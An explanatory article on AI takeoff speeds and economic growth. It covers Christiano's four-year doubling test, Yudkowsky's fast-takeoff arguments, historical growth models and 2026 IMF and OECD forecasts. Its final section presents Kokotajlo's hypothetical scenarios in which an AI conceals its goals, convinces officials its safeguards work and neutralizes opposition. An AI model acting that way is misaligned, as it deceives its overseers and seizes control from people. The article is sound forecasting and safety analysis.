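# Slow AI takeoff and economic growth: what was predicted and what the data show through 2026

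## What the takeoff benchmarks measure

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), "takeoff" means the transition in which AI goes from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Researchers disagree most about what the world would look like shortly before the most powerful systems exist. If weaker systems have already transformed the economy by then, governments and companies will have had some years to watch, make mistakes and respond, but otherwise they will have had much less warning. Economic growth became part of the debate because statisticians already measure it and because AI that could do most human work should eventually affect it.

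### What "slow" means

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) presents these categories alongside a newer definition, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in a 2018 essay called "Takeoff Speeds". Christiano's definition is based on how long world output takes to double at different stages. A takeoff that is slow by this definition could last only a few years, which Bostrom would have called moderate.

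"Slow takeoff" in the newer sense means that weaker AI systems have very large effects, including on output, years before the most powerful ones exist. These effects need not be gentle. Christiano wrote that slow takeoff seems to mean AI has "a larger impact on the world, sooner". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expects a fast takeoff, objected to that phrasing in a 2021 exchange with Christiano. Yudkowsky pointed out that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to lie further in the future. The effects come sooner only relative to the moment when superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, comes within reach. The objection is fair because "slow" describes the order of events, not their date, so a person can consistently expect a slow takeoff soon or a fast one late.

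Three views of AI and growth make different predictions about output:

- On the slow-takeoff view, AI will speed up world growth dramatically for some years before the most powerful systems arrive.
- On the fast-takeoff view, the decisive systems will arrive before weaker ones have greatly changed the economy, so output may stay near its trend until then.
- On the modest-growth view, common among economists, AI will spread as earlier technologies did and add a fraction of a percentage point, or perhaps somewhat more, to annual growth.

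Some writers say "soft" and "hard" takeoff for the first two, as *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* does in introducing the 2021 exchange.

### Output, value added and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation. If the money value of a country's output rises 5% while prices rise 2%, real GDP has grown by about 3%. Every real figure therefore depends on a price index and how it accounts for goods and services that AI makes very cheap.

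World output, or gross world product, is the real GDP of all countries combined. If half of the world economy grows 2% and the other half 4%, world output grows 3%. Each country's share depends on the weights used. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) has one summary table using the fund's usual weights, which reflect what money buys in each country, and another using market exchange rates. The usual weights give China and India a larger share of the world economy. Since both are growing faster than the United States, the choice of weights can change the world growth figure by a few tenths of a percentage point.

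GDP sums value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. An AI company that sells $10 billion of services and pays $6 billion to other firms for computing has a value added of $4 billion. The computing suppliers account for the rest. Adding up every firm's sales instead would count the computing twice, so AI revenue is not directly comparable to GDP.

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. If a workshop makes 105 chairs in the hours it used to take to make 100, its labour productivity has risen by 5%. Better tools, better methods or more machines per worker can all produce that gain. Growth in total factor productivity is the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. If output grows 3%, and extra workers and equipment explain 2 points of that, total factor productivity has grown 1%. Building many data centres could therefore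 raise a country's labour productivity while its total factor productivity hardly changes.

An annualized rate shows what one quarter's growth or sales would amount to over a full year at the same pace. Growth of 1% in a quarter becomes about 4.1% annualized, and a company with sales of $5 billion in a quarter has annualized sales of $20 billion. These figures are timely, but they can make a single good quarter look like a trend.

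### Doubling times and the current growth rate

Takeoff arguments tend to use doubling times, whereas official statistics give annual growth rates. Output that grows at a steady annual rate *g* multiplies by (1 + *g*)ⁿ over *n* years, so doubling in *n* years requires *g* = 2^(1/*n*) − 1. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years.

The world economy grew 3.5% in 2025, the latest full year, according to October 2026 IMF figures reported in ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The table compares that rate with the growth rate each doubling time would require.

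| Doubling time | Annual growth required | Distance from 3.5% | Multiple of 3.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 years | 4.4% | 0.9 points | 1.3 |
| 8 years | 9.1% | 5.6 points | 2.6 |
| 4 years | 18.9% | 15.4 points | 5.4 |
| 2 years | 41.4% | 37.9 points | 12 |
| 1 year | 100% | 96.5 points | 29 |

"Explosive growth", another common benchmark, means output rising by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent world rate. At 30%, output would double in a little over two and a half years.

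Forecasters do not expect the gap to close. The IMF put growth in 2026 at 3.1% and forecast 3.4% for 2027, assuming that the boom in AI demand will moderate (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). On December 4, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, projected 3.2% for 2026 and 3.3% for both 2027 and 2028 (Xinhua, 2026, *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026*). At any of these rates, world output takes more than twenty years to double.

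AI already affects these numbers, but its effect is hard to separate out. Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, reported the IMF's judgement that strong AI investment was offsetting an energy shock from the war in the Middle East, which had kept oil above $100 a barrel. The headline rate of world growth shows only the net effect of the two.

Growth figures are also revised after publication. In April 2026 the IMF estimated growth in 2025 at 3.4% (Xinhua, *IMF lowers global growth forecast for 2026 to 3.1 pct*, 2026), and by October its figure was 3.5%. The OECD raised its forecast for 2026 by 0.3 points between September and December. These changes are tiny compared with the 15 points that separate current growth from a four-year doubling, so world growth is a good enough measure to show that nothing like a takeoff has reached output.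 But it is too coarse to show whether AI is having a modest effect. The OECD thinks AI could raise annual productivity growth by 0.2 to 0.6 points if people come to use it more widely and intensively, and revisions could easily hide an effect at the lower end of that range.

### The four-year doubling test

Christiano defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He expects somewhat weaker but still very useful systems to come before more powerful ones, and added that an eight-year doubling would likewise precede a two-year one, and so on.

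AI Impacts reads the word "complete" as requiring the longer doubling to finish before the shorter one begins, because if overlapping periods counted, nearly every sudden jump would qualify as slow. For example, if output grew 3% a year for three years and then doubled in the fourth, it would more than double over the four years, but only because of the final year.

Takeoff counts as slow in Christiano's sense only if a four-year doubling of world output finishes before a one-year doubling begins. Neither doubling has happened, so the test has no result yet, and another five or ten years of 3.5% growth would not change that. If the modest-growth view is right and neither doubling ever comes, the test will never have a result.

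A four-year doubling can be close even when growth is low today. Years of 3%, 3%, 3% and 84% growth would complete one. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a less contrived example, using a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human work. World output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output grows 3% a year and AI output starts at about half a percent of human output, world output grows about 4% in the first year, then 6%, 11%, 24% and 53%, and more than 100% in the sixth. This takeoff is slow by the test, because output doubles over years two to five, just before it doubles in a single year. Yet people living through it would see annual growth go from nearly normal to more than 100% in five years.

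The result depends on how fast AI output grows. If it grew tenfold a year in the same model, the first one-year doubling of world output would begin when AI produced only about an eighth as much as people. World output would have grown by roughly a quarter over the preceding four years, far short of doubling, so the takeoff would be fast. The model is not a forecast, because it leaves out all bottlenecks, the tasks or inputs that AI does not improve and that therefore limit total output. It does show that slow and fast takeoffs differ little in their early years.

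A takeoff that failed the test would be unusual by historical standards. AI Impacts searched estimates of gross world product reaching back into prehistory for any time when output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled within four times as many. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without having doubled in any earlier span of 4,000 years, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Growth has followed Christiano's ordering for the roughly five thousand years since then. However, the earliest estimates are sparse, and a pattern from farming and industrial societies may not hold for an economy that runs on AI.

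The test handles one outcome badly. In 2021, Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone, with no period of enormous measured growth. He was willing to argue that no four-year doubling would come before a one-year doubling, if an AI consuming the solar system over a few days could count as the one-year doubling. Otherwise there would be no one-year doubling for the test to use, and in either case no one would be alive to measure output.

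### The looser claim about visible effects

People often use "slow takeoff" less exactly, to mean that AI's economic effects will be large and visible well before the most powerful systems arrive. Because this claim doesn't depend on a particular growth rate or interval, current evidence can bear on it, including what AI companies earn, how much firms spend on data centres, and whether output per hour is rising faster than it used to.

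What such evidence shows about slow takeoff depends partly on when the most powerful AI systems will arrive, which nobody knows. Suppose that AI's effect on output is small at the end of 2026. If those systems are twenty years away, this is compatible with the slow-takeoff view because the effect has plenty of time to grow, but if they are two years away, it is strong evidence against that view. People who agree on the economic statistics can therefore draw opposite conclusions if they disagree about how soon such systems will exist.

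Large effects from AI would not immediately show which view is right. Christiano's description of the fast scenario allows weaker systems to have significant impacts, as long as these are negligible compared with those of the decisive system. The modest-growth view is also compatible with a very large AI industry, as it was with large railway and computer industries. An observation favours one view over another only to the extent that it was less likely under the other, and neither the fast-takeoff view nor the modest-growth view sets a precise limit on what AI companies could earn.

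In 2026 the IMF and the OECD saw AI supporting growth mainly through investment and trade in chips and related equipment. Building a data centre adds to GDP during construction, whether or not the AI that later runs there makes anyone more productive. The OECD found much less change in how people work. Fewer than 10% of individuals used AI every day, and most firms that had adopted it had not yet reorganized their business around it.

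## The slow-takeoff case: large economic effects come first

The case for slow takeoff rests on the order in which people usually build things. In "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano argued that developers will build a fairly good AI before an extraordinary one, and that the fairly good one will already be valuable enough to change the world economy. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay that September, and Christiano then described in more detail what he expected to happen before the most powerful systems arrive.

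### The argument of the 2018 essay

Christiano argues that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one. He adds that the slightly worse AI would also transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. If both claims hold, the most powerful systems will arrive in a world that weaker ones have already changed. As a rough example, he suggests that an AI too weak to make world output grow 100% in a year might still make it grow 50%. He thought the gap between those two stages would probably last years, rather than months or decades.

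The first claim is hard to dispute, since almost every invention has a worse predecessor. The argument depends mostly on the second, because a system can closely resemble another in design and still have a tiny fraction of its effect. The standard example is chimpanzees, whose brains are much like ours but who have nothing like a human economy. If the last AI systems before the decisive one were like chimpanzees, they would produce little economic value, and a fast takeoff would follow. Christiano considered this the best argument for a fast takeoff.

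Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing, not for being useful, so their inability to do science or run a factory is little evidence of how hard it is to build a mind that does these things moderately well. A trait that is not being selected for can change very abruptly. AI developers select for usefulness directly, so he expected it to improve much more steadily. He thought an AI at the chimpanzee's stage of development, once optimized for useful work, would look nothing like a chimpanzee and would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage in the world of 2018.

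Christiano used the same reasoning against two related objections. One is that general AI may depend on a single missing insight, so that nothing works well until someone finds it. He answered that few technologies have developed this way, though he acknowledged nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception, and that AI applications had so far depended relatively little on key insights. The other is that AI may cross a threshold of "universality", beyond which a system can learn to do anything given enough time. Christiano replied that if universality is so valuable, developers will accept higher costs or slower systems to get it early, so the first universal systems will be weak.

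Christiano also argued in the essay that if a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that could "merely" transform the world. That investor would have earned enormous profits for six months. The argument assumes that investors can recognize the opportunity and that half the money buys a good part of the effect. Yudkowsky disputed both assumptions.

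Even if every reply succeeds, the argument doesn't establish how long the slightly worse AI would exist before the better one, and the four-year doubling test depends on that time. If the gap is only a month, nobody will have doubled the world economy with the weaker system. Slow takeoff therefore also requires AI to improve slowly enough, and people to adopt it quickly enough, for the weaker systems to have their effect first. Christiano did not treat this as certain, and later gave about a 30% chance to a one-year doubling of world output with no four-year doubling before it.

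### Deployment and self-improvement

Weak AI spreads slowly because firms have to reorganize their work around it. A very powerful AI might do that reorganizing itself and spread within weeks. Takeoff could therefore be fast if the powerful system overtakes the weak ones while firms are still working out how to use them. Christiano replied that there will be systems in between that take an intermediate time to deploy. If today's AI needs ten years to spread through an industry and the final system needs a few weeks, some system along the way should need about two years.

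The reply is reasonable, but it works only if such a system stays current long enough. If a much better one replaces it after six months, most of its effect on output may never appear, unless firms can use the new system in the arrangements they made for the old one. The reply also depends on slow deployment being a limitation of the technology, but delays from laws and permits, which Yudkowsky emphasized, need not shrink as AI improves.

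Self-improvement raises a similar problem. An AI that is good at AI research could build a better AI, which could build a better one still, and the whole process might take days. The essay argues that AI will be only moderately good at improving itself for some time before it becomes very good at it.

Christiano explained this more fully in 2021. He imagined measuring how fast people and AI together improve AI systems. At some point AI tools double that speed, even after allowing for every remaining bottleneck. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. AI's contribution would overtake the human contribution at a point when AI systems might still take about a year to double their impact. Christiano saw no reason to expect this to happen only once AI could double its abilities in ten seconds. He compared it to cultural evolution, which one would expect to overtake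 biological evolution when the two become equally fast.

A "gradual" takeoff can still be fast. If successive doublings take twelve months, six months, three months and so on, the whole series finishes within two years.

Christiano also described two ways his argument could fail. He thought a hard takeoff very likely if people would not or could not use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day started, because the unused ability would have built up and would take effect all at once. His prediction would also be wrong if some human gatekeeper kept the field as a whole from ever becoming twice as fast. The slow-takeoff view therefore depends on AI companies using their systems for research as soon as this helps.

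### Accelerating growth and the doubling test

Christiano regarded the various arguments for fast takeoff as compatible with "continuously accelerating hyperbolic growth". In exponential growth the growth rate stays the same, so every doubling takes equally long. In hyperbolic growth the rate rises as the economy gets larger, and each doubling is shorter than the last. A simple formula for this is

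*Y* = *C*/(*T* − *t*)^*a*

where *Y* is world output in year *t*, *C* sets the scale, and *a* is a positive number. Output becomes infinite at the date *T*. No real economy could do that, so the formula can only describe the period before some limit takes hold.

The growth rate at any moment is *a*/(*T* − *t*). In terms of output, this equals *a*(*Y*/*C*)^(1/*a*), so the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power 1/*a*. The smaller *a* is, the more sharply growth accelerates as output rises.

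Output doubles each time the remaining period, *T* − *t*, shrinks by a factor of *k* = 2^(1/*a*). A doubling that begins with *s* years remaining takes *s*(1 − 1/*k*) years and leaves *s*/*k* years, so each doubling takes 1/*k* times as long as the one before.

Suppose the doubling just before the first one-year doubling took *k* years. If *k* is 4 or less, output at least doubled during the preceding four years, and the takeoff passes the four-year doubling test. If *k* is more than 4, output did not double in those four years, and it cannot have doubled in any earlier four-year period because growth was slower then. So the takeoff passes exactly when 2^(1/*a*) ≤ 4, which means 1/*a* ≤ 2, or *a* ≥ 1/2. The growth rate may therefore rise as fast as the square of output but no faster. At that limit, doubling the economy quadruples its growth rate.

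Historical data suggest much gentler acceleration. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) fits a hyperbolic model with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In Roodman's preferred version, the growth rate rises with output to the power 0.55, which makes *a* about 1.8. Three other versions, which differ in whether they include earlier dates and how much detail they use after 1950, give powers between 0.43 and 0.63. The table shows what these values imply under the formula above, without the shocks.

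| Growth rate proportional to | *a* | Length of each doubling relative to the one before | Time between the first four-year doubling and the first one-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output^0.43 (Roodman's lowest estimate) | 2.3 | 74% | 7.7 years |
| Output^0.55 (his preferred estimate) | 1.8 | 68% | 5.4 years |
| Output^0.63 (his highest estimate) | 1.6 | 65% | 4.5 years |
| Output | 1 | 50% | 2 years |
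| Output² | 0.5 | 25% | None |
| Output³ | 0.33 | 12.5% | Fails the test |

If growth kept to its long-run pattern, about five years would pass between the end of the first four-year doubling of world output and the start of the first one-year doubling. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) extends a curve fitted to past growth, and it reaches infinity around 2047. On that curve, the four-year doubling would run from about mid-2034 to mid-2038, and the one-year doubling would begin late in 2043. Roodman doesn't take the infinity literally. He concludes that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and could collapse as well as explode.

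The test depends only on *a*, so the curve could get the date wrong by decades and still get the order right. But the margin is narrower for output per person. When Roodman fitted the model to that series, he estimated the power at 1.70 with a standard error of 0.34, so the limit of 2 is within one standard error. He thinks the model suits this series less well, and it does fit badly, because income per person hardly changed for millennia and then rose suddenly.

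A more basic problem with using any of these numbers to forecast AI is that the exponent describes how quickly past societies turned extra output into more people, more machines and better ideas. People take about twenty years to raise and train, whereas a company can copy a trained AI as soon as it has the computers to run it. The feedback could therefore become much stronger than it has ever been. Although slow takeoff would continue the historical pattern, the exponent can't show that AI will follow it.

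### How good the historical evidence is

The historical check by AI Impacts does not assume any growth formula. It found two exceptions to Christiano's ordering, both before 3000 BC, and the earlier one relies on an extrapolation. Output doubled in the 6,000 years after 10,000 BC, so the rule requires an earlier doubling that took no more than 24,000 years. Output grew by only $0.6 billion over the last 15,000 years of the preceding era, but doubling required growth of $1.8 billion. At that pace, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years, well over the limit.

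A third case was nearly an exception: output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled over the 1,200 years just before. It doesn't count as an exception because output had already doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200, after which it fell for a time. AI Impacts regarded this as a different kind of case, and it does look more like a recovery than a new way of growing.

The estimates behind these results are weak. AI Impacts took them from Wikipedia, which drew mostly on a series by the economist Bradford De Long. De Long found that income per person and population growth rose together between the early nineteenth century and about the Second World War, and he used this relationship to estimate incomes as far back as one million BC. Roodman doubts that a pattern from the period when people were escaping subsistence can describe the long period when they lived at it. The method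 also did poorly against figures that the economic historian Angus Maddison published later. It estimated that average income rose substantially between AD 1 and 1000, while Maddison's figures show a slight fall. In May 2020, AI Impacts added a note that the spreadsheet behind its check was temporarily wrong, and the note is still in place.

Population figures, which account for most of early output, are hardly better. In one widely used database, the estimated uncertainty is 100% in either direction for 10,000 BC, 75% for AD 1 and 25% for 1700. Since an error of 100% is as large as a doubling, nobody can say with confidence in which millennium output doubled. The two exceptions therefore deserve little weight, and so does the absence of others before about 1500. If the exceptions are real, they matter because they fall around the spread of farming, the sort of fundamental change that AI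 might resemble. Christiano has compared a takeoff that fails his test to the agricultural revolution sped up about ten thousand times.

More recent history has been less regular than a single curve suggests. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* supports Christiano's intuition with a chart of British GDP, in which the Industrial Revolution does not stand out from a smooth exponential curve. Roodman found that output for the world as a whole grew less smoothly. When he fitted his model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated histories. Similar tests for 1870 and 1913 also put actual output above the 90th percentile. Since 1990, however, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

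That slowdown is the main objection to treating hyperbolic growth as the normal course of events. *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* shows the world's doubling time falling through most of history, until the trend broke in 1960. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* questions the older trend too. It finds that a model of this type may stop predicting hyperbolic growth if one estimates a key parameter from more recent data, and that the model probably exaggerates how much innovation contributed to growth before modern times. These criticisms weaken the reason for expecting any explosion in growth, so they mostly favour the economists who expect none and do little to support the fast-takeoff view.

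### What the post-war boom already permits

Christiano's ordering can also be stated generally, as a doubling over 4*n* years coming before any doubling over *n* years. Under this rule, a four-year doubling must follow one that took no more than sixteen years. World output doubled in about fifteen years during the boom after the Second World War, growing by an average of 4.7% a year, so a four-year doubling that started now would already satisfy the rule.

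It would do so only narrowly. After a fifteen-year doubling, the next can be as short as 3.75 years. After the nineteen-year doubling from 2000 to 2019, the next could be no shorter than 4.75 years, so the result depends entirely on the post-war boom. If growth during the boom had averaged 0.3 percentage points less, the doubling would have taken sixteen years and left no margin.

The general rule is therefore quite permissive. World growth could jump from 3.5% to 19% a year, with no intermediate stage, and still satisfy it. If the first one-year doubling began as soon as the four-year doubling ended, the world would have gone from ordinary growth to a completed one-year doubling in five years, and the takeoff would count as slow under the four-year test. A takeoff classified as slow may still leave little time to prepare.

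### Christiano's 2021 checklist

Growth in world output is a late signal, so Yudkowsky pressed Christiano to say what else his view predicted. Christiano answered in a live conversation, and many of his answers are rough, but they describe a future in which AI becomes one of the largest industries before any system is powerful enough to take over the world.

| Signature | Christiano's estimate for 2021 | What he expected before the most powerful systems |
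|---|---|---|
| Spending on automating AI research | About $10 billion a year on AI research of every kind | Hundreds of billions of dollars at Google |
| Investment in AI and its hardware | About $100 billion a year on hardware research, in addition to AI research | Trillions of dollars |
| AI revenue | No figure | Probably trillions of dollars |
| Chip-making | No figure | A massive expansion, with buyers bidding up the prices of inputs |
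| Valuations of AI companies | No figure | Speculative rises that finance AI investment worth a significant share of world output |
| Size of the largest technology companies | Google at 1% of the US economy | Google and its peers at 10–20% |
| Revenue from AI coding tools | A starting level below $10 million a year | Doubling every year |
| World growth | 3–4% a year | A year of 10% growth "before doom" |

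Christiano did not make clear whether he meant trillions of investment per year or in total. He compared the figure with annual ones, but shortly afterwards spoke of an industry that had invested trillions overall, which is much easier to reach. He also did not say whether the share of the US economy meant the companies' sales or their value added.

Christiano expected hopes of future profit to drive most of the investment. He thought AI revenue could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year if technology companies simply redirected their existing research spending. He did not expect steel production to rise at that stage, and thought it might fall as manufacturers shifted capacity to computers. On this account, much of AI's early growth would displace other activity, so the industry could become very large before total output grew much faster.

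Christiano's prediction about coding tools started from Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI had recently released and that he considered not yet useful. He expected "maybe something like" $10 million of revenue in 2022, doubling each year, which would reach $160 million in 2026 and pass $10 billion in 2032. His main claim was that revenue would climb steadily from a modest level. Much faster growth would contradict his numbers, but a sudden jump from almost nothing to a huge income would be stronger evidence against the view behind them.

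Output growing at 10% a year takes about seven years to double, so a year of 10% growth would fall well short of the pace needed for a four-year doubling. Christiano thought such a year was very likely, but said it might come too late to be of much help. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude growth that was only a rebound from a pandemic or recession. If AI had clearly caused the growth, he was willing to say it looked like the beginning of what Christiano had predicted.

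Christiano also predicted that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would lose its very high markup and do worse on the stock market than other companies exposed to AI. This was a judgement about competition between chip-makers, and slow takeoff does not depend on it.

None of the signatures has a date, so one that hasn't appeared could still be late. Christiano did accept that his prediction would have been wrong if the world had been transformed beyond recognition in 2025. Some signatures also separate the two views better than others. Yudkowsky said AI investment and revenue in the trillions sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model, but he could accept a good deal of useful AI and commercial success below that scale.

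Christiano's argument depends on how quickly spending grows as well as how much is spent. He thought that sudden leaps in performance mostly happen in fields where nobody has spent much. His example was AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, whose leap he attributed to a large laboratory taking over a problem on which individual programmers had set the standard. Once an industry has spent trillions, its researchers have already found the easy improvements, and no single project can expect to pull far ahead. This no longer holds if spending rises too abruptly. Christiano conceded that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the world had spent $100 billion on AI research in total and then spent $1 trillion in a single year.

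## The fast-takeoff case: output need not rise beforehand

Yudkowsky agreed that the most powerful AI will have predecessors that people can identify in hindsight, but he denied that a predecessor with most of the technology must also have much of the impact. If he is right, world output can stay on trend until the decisive system arrives.

### Most of the technology, little of the impact

One example in the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that physicists built at the University of Chicago. An hour before the pile could sustain a chain reaction, it almost could, but it produced hardly any power. The difference was in the multiplication factor, the number of neutrons in one generation of the reaction for each neutron in the generation before. Over 10,000 generations, a factor of 0.999 reduces the number of neutrons to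 about a 22,000th of its starting value, while a factor of 1.001 increases it about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky thought that AI systems that improve AI systems could cross a similar threshold, with very little to see beforehand.

Christiano replied that if the final system could improve itself to an overwhelming level in a day, some system years earlier could have done so in a month, and would have taken off first. On his account, AI's contribution to research overtakes the human one gradually. As long as people and AI work together, his account describes AI research better than the reactor analogy does, because human researchers keep progress going while the AI is too weak to sustain it alone. The reactor analogy is a better fit for an AI that works on its own design without human help.

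Yudkowsky put more weight on the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. By his rough estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano's essay had already answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, but Yudkowsky replied that it did not select humans for usefulness either. Our ancestors survived by chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the brains that resulted could also build nuclear power plants. He argued that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so some fairly small change to an ape's brain must have made humans capable in many fields at once. He concluded that AI developers could come across a similar change before their earlier, shallower systems had spread through the economy.

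He granted that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim directly for generality, and that language models such as GPT-3 had already become broad without becoming deep. The human case shows that a small change in design can produce an enormous jump in ability. But the dispute about output depends on how much AI companies will earn before they find such a change, and the human case is little help in estimating that.

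Yudkowsky also used examples from business. He could think of no earlier company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value, and no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin that carried a tenth as many transactions. People remember these cases because they broke away from everything before them, so they can't show how often such breaks happen. Christiano expected sudden leaps in individual projects all the time, but rarely at the leading edge of a field where people already spend heavily.

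Yudkowsky answered that heavy spending on AI may not go to the decisive approach. He compared this to the Wright brothers, whose work was a tiny part of all research on ways to travel. Somebody might spend $1 billion on the decisive approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. Christiano thought that if a world-ending system could appear this suddenly, products earning $100 billion a year should appear suddenly too. Yudkowsky did not expect such products, mainly because of regulation.

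### Regulation as the brake on output

Yudkowsky thought that modern economies block most of the gains from moderate cleverness. His usual example was vaccines. Scientists can design one in about a day but may need years to get permission to sell it. Even if approval took only one year, cutting the design time from a day to an hour would shorten the whole process by less than 0.3%.

He thought rules were also the main obstacle to better houses, aircraft and medical technology. Perfect AI translation would not change the laws on immigration and foreign hiring. The company whose AI ended the world might be able to build a true self-driving car with the same technology, but would not yet have permission to sell it. Only an AI clever enough to bypass governments entirely would escape these limits, so he expected world output to stay on trend until one existed.

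Christiano answered that AI could help people make factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and the contents of data centres. Some governments might refuse to allow this, but he thought it unlikely that all of them would. Yudkowsky replied that the whole developed world rejects open borders, and that regulators everywhere make the same mistakes.

The comparison with open borders is weak, because many voters oppose immigration, whereas governments compete to attract factories. A single large exception would also show up in the statistics. If a country with a fifth of world output grew 30% in a year while the rest grew 3%, world output would grow 8.4%. Regulation is a good reason to expect slow change in medicine and housing, but a much weaker reason to expect no change in total output. Regulation also supports the modest-growth view at least as well as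 Yudkowsky's, since rules would hold back ordinary AI whether or not a system that can defeat governments ever comes.

*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* says that some people would not count ChatGPT as evidence for slow takeoff, because they had always expected governments to keep such systems from changing housing or medicine. The post therefore suggests a separate term for a world with very strong AI tools that don't make everybody rich. Rules that stop people from using AI to build houses would probably not stop them from using it for safety research.

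Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, explained why he expected Yudkowsky to give a four-year doubling of world output a very low probability. Someone has to build AI that can double output, and this has to happen at least four years before superintelligence. Companies then have to apply it across many industries, and regulators have to let them. Each requirement lowers the probability, but by less than if they were independent, because slow AI progress, for instance, would give both companies and regulators more time to adjust.

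### What Yudkowsky said would count against him

Yudkowsky had called trillions of dollars in AI revenue and investment "pretty darn prohibited". He had also accepted that 10% world growth clearly due to AI would favour Christiano, partly because AI would have taken so long to become dangerous.

He qualified both statements. His model did not strictly rule out 10% growth, because ordinary machine learning might become useful in enough separate fields to produce it while work on general AI made little progress. He could also imagine chatbots that persuaded hundreds of millions of people to give away much of their income. He did not expect this, but such chatbots might make trillions in profit and attract investment on the same scale. He thought it more plausible that companion chatbots would be a hundred-billion-dollar industry within ten years.

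Just over an hour after the "prohibited" remark, Yudkowsky wrote that a trillion dollars might go into what looked like AI research and that the decisive system could still be an odd prototype developed apart from it. He therefore predicts both that bureaucracy will keep AI's economic effects fairly small and that the last technological step will be abrupt. Trillions in revenue would be strong evidence against the first prediction, but he could still hold the second.

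Coding tools offered an earlier test, but Christiano and Yudkowsky did not settle on a bet about them. Christiano expected revenue to rise smoothly. Yudkowsky said he could not justify being very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He was reluctant to bet on the future at all, but if he were to bet on a jump in revenue, he would choose something lightly regulated, such as coding or companion chatbots. He also warned that revenue could understate the technology's value, because competition might keep prices low.

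### Kokotajlo's argument from two different lags

In December 2020, nine months before that exchange, Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that output is a poor gauge of AI progress even if takeoff is slow in other ways. He later founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organization. 80,000 Hours introduced him as one of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over by 2030.

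His essay is about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could be the day a company deploys or finishes training a dangerous system, or years earlier if less advanced systems have already made a bad outcome hard to prevent. The loss will probably be gradual, without an exact date.

Faster growth and the point of no return are both effects of AI capability, but they may depend on different capabilities and take different lengths of time to follow. Let *G* be the year in which AI becomes able to speed up the world economy, and *g* the number of years before growth actually rises. Let *P* be the year in which AI becomes able to cause a point of no return, and *p* the number of years before it does. Growth rises first only if

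*G* + *g* < *P* + *p*

Suppose economically useful systems arrive in 2030 and take six years to raise growth, while dangerous ones arrive in 2033 and take one year to bring about a point of no return. The point of no return then comes in 2034 and growth rises in 2036, even though the useful systems arrived first. Kokotajlo argued that anyone who expects the two effects at about the same time has to show that the capabilities are closely related and that the lags are similar.

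He gave several reasons why the lag might be longer for growth. Firms have to design and test products, build factories and displace established competitors. They also need AI that costs less than the workers it replaces, whereas a system that costs a million dollars a day could still direct a political faction. An AI with harmful goals might succeed without conquering anyone, simply by convincing officials that its safeguards work and that its critics are paranoid, which many respected people would already be telling them. Rival governments might also keep their best systems to themselves, so few firms could use the technology for faster growth even though it existed.

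Two of Kokotajlo's scenarios show how output could mislead in either direction. In the first, weaker AI systems are already very profitable, many developers have comparable ones, and smaller failures have alarmed the public. But new technology takes several years to spread widely enough to affect world output. During that delay, a developer creates an AI that conceals its real goals and soon neutralizes its opposition. By the time the robots and self-driving cars of a few years earlier have spread, far more advanced technology exists, and growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without a period of 30% growth in between. This takeoff fails the four-year doubling test even though people had plenty of warning.

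In the second scenario, a government joins with a leading technology company and requisitions the country's major computing centres. They scale up existing designs and produce a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. It handles objects badly but predicts people well, and it can soon neutralize its opposition. Its cost, restrictions on its use and a shortage of computing power delay its effect on the economy, so output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The takeoff therefore counts as slow by this test, even though the decisive system came with little warning.

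Kokotajlo invented both cases as illustrations and gave no probability for either, so they show that the test can mislead but not how often it would. He thought the conditions he cared about were probably correlated with slow takeoff as Christiano defined it, but not strongly.

### The conquest analogy

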